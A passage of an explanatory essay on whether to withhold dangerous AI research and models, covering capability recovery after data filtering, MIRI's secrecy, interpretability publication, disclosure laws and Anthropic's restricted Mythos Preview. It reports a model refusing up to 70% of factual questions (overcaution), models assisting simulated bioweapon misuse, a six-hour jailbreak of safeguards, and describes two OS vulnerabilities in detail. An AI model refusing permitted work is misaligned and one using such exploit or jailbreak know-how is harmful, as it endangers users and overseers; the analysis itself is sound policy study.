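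Wei's team had no copy of Evo 2 trained on the excluded viruses, so it could not measure exactly how much capability the filter had removed. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, addressed this by training their own protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As intended, filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. It also worked better on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, compared with 99% as much for other mutations.

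Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost everything. The table compares the three tests. The cost of Evo 2's computing is based on $4 an hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues assume for the same kind of chip.

| Model | Left out of training | Fine-tuned by | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | Viruses of humans, animals and plants | Wei and colleagues | About $116 | Most of the gap closed on mutations |
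| Language model, 6.9 billion | Text on dangerous biology | O'Brien and colleagues | About $50 | Knowledge returned slowly over 10,000 steps |
| Protein model, 3 billion | All viral proteins and close relatives | Maiwald and colleagues | $47–79 | Nearly full recovery |

Recovery costs more for larger models. By the same estimate, it cost about $15 for a protein model with 650 million parameters, roughly a quarter of the cost for the model almost five times as large. At that rate, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one tested would cost about $5,000. Two model sizes are weak evidence for this projection, but even $5,000 would stop only people with little money or little interest.

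These tests measured how well models predict sequences, rank mutations or answer questions, not anyone's ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to estimate danger from such scores. They still considered their result sensitive enough to withhold their trained models, filtered data and fine-tuning code, though they published the cost.

Filtering also does less harm to honest research because retraining Evo 2 to recover the lost capability is cheap. A virologist who needs the model to understand human viruses can retrain it for about what an attacker would pay. The filter therefore mainly stops people who lack the skill to fine-tune a model, who may be a large share of those who would misuse a dangerous technology.

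Maiwald and colleagues recommend controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them. Their results give some support to controlling the data. Training models on other families of viruses did not make them good at a family missing from their training data, so an attacker would need data on that particular family. But the sequences of known viruses are already public and cannot be withdrawn, so controls would work best on data that scientists have yet to produce, such as new measurements of how mutations change a virus.

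That could do harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how a proposal to restrict pathogen data according to risk would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. A committee that took two weeks to approve each request would have delayed that work, at a time when nobody knew which laboratory would need the data next. Any such system would need a way to release data on a new outbreak immediately, including to laboratories that had never applied for access.

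## Keeping model details and safety research private

Safety research can also make AI more powerful. Researchers who want to control a system need to understand how it works, and someone else may use that understanding to build a stronger one. They worry less about criminals than about ordinary AI companies, which may use the research to develop dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them.

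### The institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described this as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, told Axios that the policy would at least give other researchers evidence about its consequences.

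MIRI was looking for a new basis for AI, easier to understand and control than neural networks. Soares could not tell in advance whether success would also help people build more powerful systems, so he compared the possible results to two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large an error might be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's results were like that, he thought it should publish them widely. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but researchers used it to invent methods that can. Results of that kind might speed up dangerous AI years later, so he wanted the option of delaying their publication for a very long time.

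His other reasons had more to do with productivity. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, because checking each one took so much effort. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before making it public. Soares also thought outsiders would get little from half-finished work. He compared it to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

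These arguments would justify keeping even harmless work private for a while, so an outsider couldn't infer from MIRI's silence that it had found anything dangerous.

### What MIRI got for its secrecy

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the main closed project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. In an online discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee wrote that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. By then, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* had moved research below policy and public communication in MIRI's priorities.

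Ambitious research often fails when it's done openly too, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was the cause. But it suggests that the secrecy protected little, since a method that doesn't work is unlikely to speed up anyone's AI. Other researchers also can't learn from a failure that nobody has described, and might spend years on the same idea.

Soares had expected substantial drawbacks: MIRI would get less feedback, find it harder to recruit and raise money, and give less help to researchers elsewhere. Outside criticism might have exposed a flaw in the theory sooner. But even before 2018, only a handful of outsiders had examined MIRI's work closely, and most academics had no interest in it. The policy therefore probably lost MIRI only a few good critics, but that is still a serious loss for a small group working on an unusual theory.

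The evidence on recruitment is mixed. Six months after the announcement, MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) said that its recruiting was increasingly paying off, and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But nobody can know how many other people would have applied if they had been able to read the research.

MIRI's income held up better than one might expect. Its spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to about $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic. But an annual review written for donors said there was no way for it to judge MIRI's private work. MIRI's silence could mean that it had important secrets, that it had nothing worth publishing, or that its staff enjoyed believing they had secrets. Yet refusing to fund secret research would give researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas. The review suggested that major donors could read the private work and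 vouch for it to everyone else.

The foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, more than all of MIRI's other donors combined. The foundation had increased its support in 2017 partly because an outside expert admired a paper MIRI had published. MIRI could therefore draw on a reputation it had earned through published work. A new organization that began in secret would have much more trouble raising money.

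### Interpretability and new model designs

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan raised the same problem for a much larger field in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the individual parts of a neural network do, and hope to use this to detect, for example, whether a model is deceiving its users. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that publication helped the field grow, let strangers find mistakes and gave newcomers a way to get noticed. But they worried that engineers who understand a network better can also improve it.

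They knew of two papers on new model designs whose authors confirmed that interpretability research had been a core motivation. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that search the earlier text for the current word and predict that whatever followed it last time will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs. Dursley", an induction head helps the model write "Dursley" after the next "Mrs."

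One of the two papers, from December 2022, introduced a design called H3. In standard language models, a mechanism called attention compares every word with every other, so this step takes about 100 times as much computing for a text of 10,000 words as for one of 1,000. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* explains that with H3's alternative, the computing grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, so the longer text takes about 13 times as much. Older designs of this type were bad at recalling what had followed a word earlier in the text. The H3 team turned the behavior of induction heads into a small test, saw where those designs failed, and built one that passed.

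Interpretability contributed to a new design, but mainly by supplying a test. The underlying mathematics came from other research, and computer scientists had used similar memory tests before. Chan replied to the case study that he knew of no advance of this kind that had lasted in leading models. That was reasonable in 2023 but needs qualifying now. Later that year two researchers, one of them from the H3 team, built partly on H3 to create Mamba. AI21 Labs used Mamba in its Jamba models in 2024, and IBM used a later version in Granite 4.0 in 2025. These are commercial products, but they weren't the most capable models of their time. The companies that make the most capable models mostly keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't check whether those models use the idea.

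*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford University website, goes further and credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. It counts engineers' informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the claim easier to support.

Hobbhahn and Chan did not find the short list of examples very reassuring. Interpretability had done little for capabilities, but perhaps only because it was not yet good enough to be very useful for anything. If it becomes useful for safety, it will probably also become useful for capabilities. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the effect on capabilities, so a record of harmless publications is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless.

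### How much to share, and with whom

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case whether to publish. Researchers could first show a fundamental insight to a few trusted people, and publish low-risk work widely. Hobbhahn and Chan considered insights into how networks work the riskiest, because these can lead to new designs or training methods. Techniques for detecting what a model represents seemed safer to them, and further examples of something already known seemed safer still.

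One reader of their post argued for publishing because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. A commenter on the H3 case study cited the same imbalance as a reason not to publish. Suppose safety researchers make 20 useful discoveries a year and capabilities researchers make 2,000. One more discovery that helps both groups equally adds 5% to safety progress and only 0.05% to capabilities progress, which favors publication. But there are far more capabilities researchers who might think of a use for it, and the commenter believed that capabilities are also easier to improve. If so, the discovery would not help both groups equally. Deciding whether to publish therefore also requires some idea of what each group would do with the particular result.

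It is better to compare the benefits and risks of publication in terms of time. The blogger 1a3orn, whom another reader quoted, argued that engineers improve tools through thousands of small changes, which they can't make to tools they have never seen. 1a3orn would accept AI arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models. That is a worthwhile trade only if publication saves more than six months of necessary safety work. Nobody can measure either quantity well, but researchers can at least ask who would use a finding and for what.

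Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison of help and harm also applies here. It supports publishing a method for spotting deception, a warning that a common safeguard fails, or an account of a failed approach, because many people can use these and they give developers little new power. It supports withholding a method for cheaper training if the few safety researchers who need it could receive it privately. Some safety tests also become less useful once developers know them, because a company can train its model to pass without making it honest. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggested keeping some tests in reserve.

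Private sharing requires a group that people can join and trust. Soares wanted a large interpretability community whose members would share freely with one another, keep their findings private and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. James Payor, who also favored more secrecy, admitted that he had no good plan for sharing beyond a single research group. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that secrecy would damage a young field and that people should mostly avoid research that would do harm if published. That is sensible when researchers have a choice, but MIRI's researchers believed they might need some of the dangerous ideas.

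### Learning from human feedback

A similar argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which clearly changed the industry. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers train a second model on these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the first model to produce answers that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, published an influential version in 2017. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The company used the method in ChatGPT that November.

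Stephen Casper, whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, noted in 2023 that the method was "changing the world" and had prompted hasty retrospectives on whether it did more good than harm. Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work, argued that it was a necessary step toward studying harder alignment problems, and that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. His critics replied that ChatGPT had brought a great deal of money and competition into AI.

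Both could be right. The method trained models to refuse many harmful requests and also made them much easier to sell. It didn't solve the problem of judging answers people can't check, since a model may learn to sound convincing instead of being correct. But keeping the method secret might not have prevented the rush, because OpenAI had described it publicly months before ChatGPT appeared, and the rush began only after people could use the product. Launching ChatGPT probably contributed more to the rush than publishing the method did, although the publication helped competitors catch up afterwards.

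### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave the model's scores on dozens of tests but not its size, design, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding these details. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time and that he expected safety to become more important later.

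An outsider can hardly tell whether a company withholds model details for safety or for competitive advantage, because the same details would help an honest competitor and a reckless one. The company also gives up little by withholding them, so its willingness to do so doesn't reveal much about its motives. A critic would need to see the details to judge whether publishing them would be dangerous. The company may also want to avoid lawsuits, since a description of the training data could help authors sue for copyright infringement.

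A company's later conduct gives some evidence of whether safety was its main reason for secrecy. If it was, one would expect the company to give regulators or independent auditors the details in confidence, and to publish them once they no longer gave anyone an advantage. OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside advisers. But it still had not published GPT-4's design when it removed the model from ChatGPT in April 2025, even though Meta had let anyone download a model of roughly similar ability in July 2024. By then the safety argument for secrecy about GPT-4 was weak, but OpenAI could still have argued that the details would reveal something about its newer models.

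The secrecy made GPT-4's results harder to check. Horace He, a software engineer, gave the model easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It solved all ten published before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. This suggested that the older problems were in GPT-4's training data, but nobody outside OpenAI could be sure without a description of that data.

Competitors can also learn what is possible from published test scores. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and showed that its results improved with more training and more time to reason. OpenAI kept the method and the model's full reasoning secret, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published both the method and the weights of R1, which performed about as well. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but every laboratory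 could see from OpenAI's results that it was worth pursuing. Regulators need such results too, but when a company publishes them, competitors also see them.

### What companies now have to disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies on 100 questions about how they build their models and what happens after release. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some questions and added new companies. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Meta and DeepSeek scored only 31 and 32 even though both had released open-weight models, because a company can give away a model without explaining how it made it. IBM scored 95, so a business can disclose a lot, though IBM doesn't compete for the most capable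 model and has less to keep private.

California and the European Union now require some disclosure. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

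| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model, with a summary of risk assessments | Summary of training data; shortened safety documents where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Government only | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Full safety framework and risk reports for the most capable models; design, size and computing on request |
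| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to government | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Neither requires a company to publish the design details that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. The European rules let the regulator ask for those details in confidence, so it can examine a model without revealing them to the company's rivals. The public then has to trust the regulator to understand what it receives and to act on it.

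SB 53 also addresses mixed motives for withholding information. A company may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own security, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators may later be able to compare the company's explanation with the original, a modest check that was not available for the GPT-4 report.

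### Rivals testing each other

Companies can also let outsiders test a model's behavior without revealing how they built it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

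Neither company had to reveal its models' design or training data, and each learned about weaknesses that its own tests might have missed. But the models were already on sale, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. Each company also chose what to test and publish, knowing that the other was testing its models in return. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. Without a legal right of access, testers need permission from the company whose model they want to examine.

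## Claude Mythos Preview: a model kept from the public

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. It hoped they would repair their code before attackers had a similar model.

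Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how the company tested the model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code and ran the program to test possible flaws. If it found one, it wrote a report with a demonstration. Each copy of the model worked on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

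Within weeks the model had found thousands of flaws that it rated as serious, including some in every major operating system and browser. It was also much better than its predecessors at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines an attack to one part of the browser, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's computer.

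Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a way to run commands on other people's machines, and had a complete exploit the next morning. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, this is the most worrying result, because a public release would have helped the many people who could use an exploit but not write one.

### A bet on a head start

Anthropic expected other developers to build models with the same skills soon, and feared that some would release them carelessly. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) presented the restricted release as a way to give defenders a head start. The project's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers. If they fixed the worst flaws before a similar model arrived, that model would be less useful to attackers.

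Carlini and his co-authors think such models will eventually help defenders more than attackers, but that the transition will be dangerous because defenders won't have caught up yet. They compare the models to fuzzers, which test software with random input. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but developers now routinely use them to test their own code.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which every leading laboratory was pursuing. That makes the prediction about rivals more believable but also limits what Anthropic could achieve by keeping one model private. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that restricting release "only buys time", since Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly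 by training on those models' output.

The value of that time depended on how many flaws the partners could repair. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but repairs were far behind.

### What the public could check

Anthropic published a 245-page system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, along with the technical post by Carlini and colleagues. The post explained a few patched flaws in detail. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company withheld their details. It did publish two complete exploits for old Linux flaws, reasoning that both flaws had been patched for over a year.

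Two of the published flaws mattered in the later argument over whether other models could have found them. One had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years. Its code for sharing files over a network copied up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a space that held only 96. The excess overwrote other memory, and the model wrote an exploit that used this to take complete control of the machine.

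The other, a much subtler flaw, had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. When data goes missing on a network connection, OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It orders two positions in the data by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which works only if they are less than about two billion apart. An attacker could send a position roughly two billion away from the real data. OpenBSD would then treat this position as both before the gap and after everything received so far. It would delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

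Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for a total of under $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

For unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string, or write a second document that produces the same string. Once a flaw is patched, Anthropic can publish the original report, and anyone can compute its hash to confirm that the report existed on April 7. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw. For flaws reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was August 20.

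This is a good way to prevent a company from inventing evidence afterwards. But Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about what a file contains until the file is public, and the file could be empty. They also published only 15 hashes, though they claimed thousands of flaws. To support the larger number, they said that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

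In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie supported holding the model back but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". They particularly wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that did not exist, because people have to check every report. They called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic researchers.

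Anthropic answered part of this in May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 reported open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved a high or critical rating. That is only about 69% of the real ones, so the 198 reports in April had probably made the model's judgment look better than it was.

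If the company used the same procedure as in April, the model had already discarded its weaker findings before anyone reviewed them. In that case, the figures don't show how many false alarms it raised before filtering, which Schneier and Lie had asked about. But the rate after filtering is more useful to a maintainer with many reports to read, and one false alarm in ten is low. Anthropic still chose what to measure and publish. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run such projects.

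### Who received the model and who waited

The launch partners also included Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic gave access to over 40 more organizations, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the NSA is among those with access.

Starting with large software makers makes sense because one repair by Microsoft can protect hundreds of millions of people. A hospital outside the program also benefits if it installs the patch. But the program did nothing directly for software that only a few hospitals or power companies use. Schneier and Lie worried most about medical devices, factory control systems and regional banks. They thought the model would be weaker on such unfamiliar code, but that an attacker who knew the field could make up for that weakness. They wanted specialists in those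 fields to have access, and they objected to a private company deciding whose systems to defend first.

One reader of the essay replied that software in those fields is so insecure that nobody needs Mythos to break into it. That may be true, in which case withholding the model protected these organizations less than others. They would still have benefited from help finding and repairing their flaws.

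Governments outside the United States had the same complaint. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reported that Germany's chief banking supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged European governments to ask Anthropic or the US government for access. European banks rely on old, complicated systems and, unlike JPMorganChase, could not use the model to check them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to get access. The Brussels research institute CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company to see a threat to Europe's own infrastructure.

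The White House also had a say in who got access to Mythos. When Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations in the spring, the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. Anthropic denied the shortage. It told Axios for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking with the government about adding more organizations.

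On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 new members of Project Glasswing in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company looked for organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They included power, water and healthcare organizations, and all new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

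Eight weeks into the program, this answered some of the criticism about who was missing. The rule still favored larger organizations, and Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such tools. No process could vet that many both quickly and carefully.

### Outsiders with access on the first day

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group in a private Discord channel reached the model without an invitation on the day it was announced, by guessing its web address. Fortune (2026), relying on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor.

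The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no effect on its core systems.

This was less serious than a leak of the model's weights would have been, because the group had no copy to keep or pass on, and Anthropic could cut off the group's access. But the method required little skill. A spy agency could have tried it too, and would have had no reason to tell a journalist. The restriction could protect the public only as well as the least careful company with a connection to the model, and each new member or contractor made unauthorized access harder to prevent.

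### How far behind the others were

On April 30, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in tests of attack skills. OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.5 to the public. If the two models were equivalent, the head start lasted about three weeks.

One set of tests consists of 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* lists the best earlier models at 52.4% and 48.6%.

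AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers. The model has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from one computer to another and reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

Nobody defends this network, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in. Many real organizations have networks like that, but a bank with a security team watching its systems does not. The tests also reveal little about the model's ability to find unknown flaws in heavily tested software, which Anthropic had emphasized.

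The comparison also turned out to have used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic had given its partners. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before.

| AISI test | Mythos Preview, early version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
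|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% | No comparable figure |
| "The Last Ones", completed attempts | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in the May report | 6 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", completed attempts | None | None | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to settle much, since two equally capable models would differ by three or more completed attempts on "The Last Ones" about a quarter of the time. But the result on "Cooling Tower" points in the same direction, as do harder tests of exploit writing. One of these, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview reached the most serious level of attack on at least 16 of them, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. Anthropic supported the development of this test, so some caution is warranted.

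In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen such tests into one index. It estimates that the version given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On that trend, the difference between the two models is three or four months of ordinary progress. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

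The true head start was therefore probably a matter of months, but GPT-5.5 still reduced its value. An attacker doesn't need the best exploit writer to break into a poorly protected network. OpenAI had added safeguards against such use, but in six hours AISI's testers developed a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

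The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may not have needed its extra caution, or had restricted the model because it lacked the computers to serve everyone. Skeptics also pointed out that no catastrophe had followed the release of GPT-5.5. But Anthropic had to decide before it could see how GPT-5.5 performed or how people used it. As with GPT-2, the absence of a catastrophe after a weaker model's release is poor evidence that a stronger one would be safe, especially one without safeguards.

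### Whether cheaper models could find the same flaws

Stanislav Fort raised another objection within days of the announcement. He argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small models anyone can download could already do much of what Anthropic had showcased. Fort works for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws.

Fort's team gave eight models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, explained its role in the system, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b, a small model, identified the whole chain of errors and proposed essentially the right repair. Kimi K2 partly succeeded. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the code as safe.

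Fort concluded that no single model was best at security work and that success depended mainly on the system that selects code for the model to examine and checks its results. With such a system, cheap models could search all the code, which might uncover more flaws than having one expensive model search a few parts of it.

The first criticism was that AISLE had given the models too much help. Its OpenBSD prompt told them to consider how the code compared positions that had wrapped around, which nearly described the flaw. Most of the work is finding the right few lines in an operating system, and Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not test this. AISLE later reported finding the FreeBSD flaw with a fuller search system built around cheap models, but did not report the same for OpenBSD.

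Chase Brower, a reader, found a second problem when he gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. Fort's team then tested six models on the original and repaired versions, three times each, and published the results on April 9. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b recognized the repaired version as safe every time. Three of the others raised a false alarm in all three runs.

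A model that flags both versions as dangerous has not shown that it can find flaws, because it might flag any code that looks risky. Fort accepted the point about false alarms and argued that this is why the surrounding system matters. That is reasonable, but the system then needs a reliable way to reject bad reports. Mythos Preview can often do this by writing an exploit and running it.

AISLE asked the small models how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw, but didn't ask them to build working exploits. Their answers were often sensible. The real attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but each message had room for only a fraction of that, so Mythos Preview spread the attack over several messages. None of the small models suggested this. Several proposed other ways around the limit, but nobody tested them. Fort said this kind of invention was what really set Mythos Preview apart,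 though he expected the gap to narrow if the small models could use tools.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to Anthropic's in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked each model eight times to find the vulnerability. Three were leading commercial models and two came from DeepSeek and Qwen. None gave a completely correct answer. On OpenBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 missed the flaw all eight times, while Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function every time but made it the main finding only once. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of eight attempts, after first naming a wrong one.

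The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then found the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the three underlying errors every time, but all three only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro found none of the three.

Semgrep's results support the criticism that AISLE had removed the hardest part of the task, but they don't show that older models could never do it. A model that fails eight times in a row could still have a success rate of almost one in three, and a defender can run a cheap model hundreds of times. A fair comparison would also require Mythos Preview's success rate when given the same file. Semgrep concluded that filtering code with conventional tools before asking a model works better than giving it the whole file. Semgrep sells such tools and admitted that the result was "not unwelcome".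 AISLE and Anthropic also had products to sell, and Anthropic's was the largest of the three.

Epoch AI's review resolves much of the dispute by separating finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch AI considers the improvement in writing exploits clear but is less sure about the improvement in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also spent heavily on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

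Before Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, curl's developers had searched the code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, a much larger program, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers.

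AISLE's experiment therefore does little to undermine Anthropic's decision. The company's researchers explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Withholding a model that is exceptional at writing exploits makes sense even if cheaper models can find many of the same flaws.

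The experiment is more useful as advice to defenders outside Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues also recommended that these defenders start using public models immediately, having used Opus 4.6 themselves to find serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Organizations without Mythos Preview lost something, but they could already find more flaws than most of them had the staff to repair.

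### The public version

Anthropic had always intended to release models of this class once it could block dangerous uses. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. On May 22 it wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards, and on June 2 it repeated that it had not yet developed them.

One week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on June 2, or Anthropic may have decided to accept more risk, but its public statements don't make clear which.

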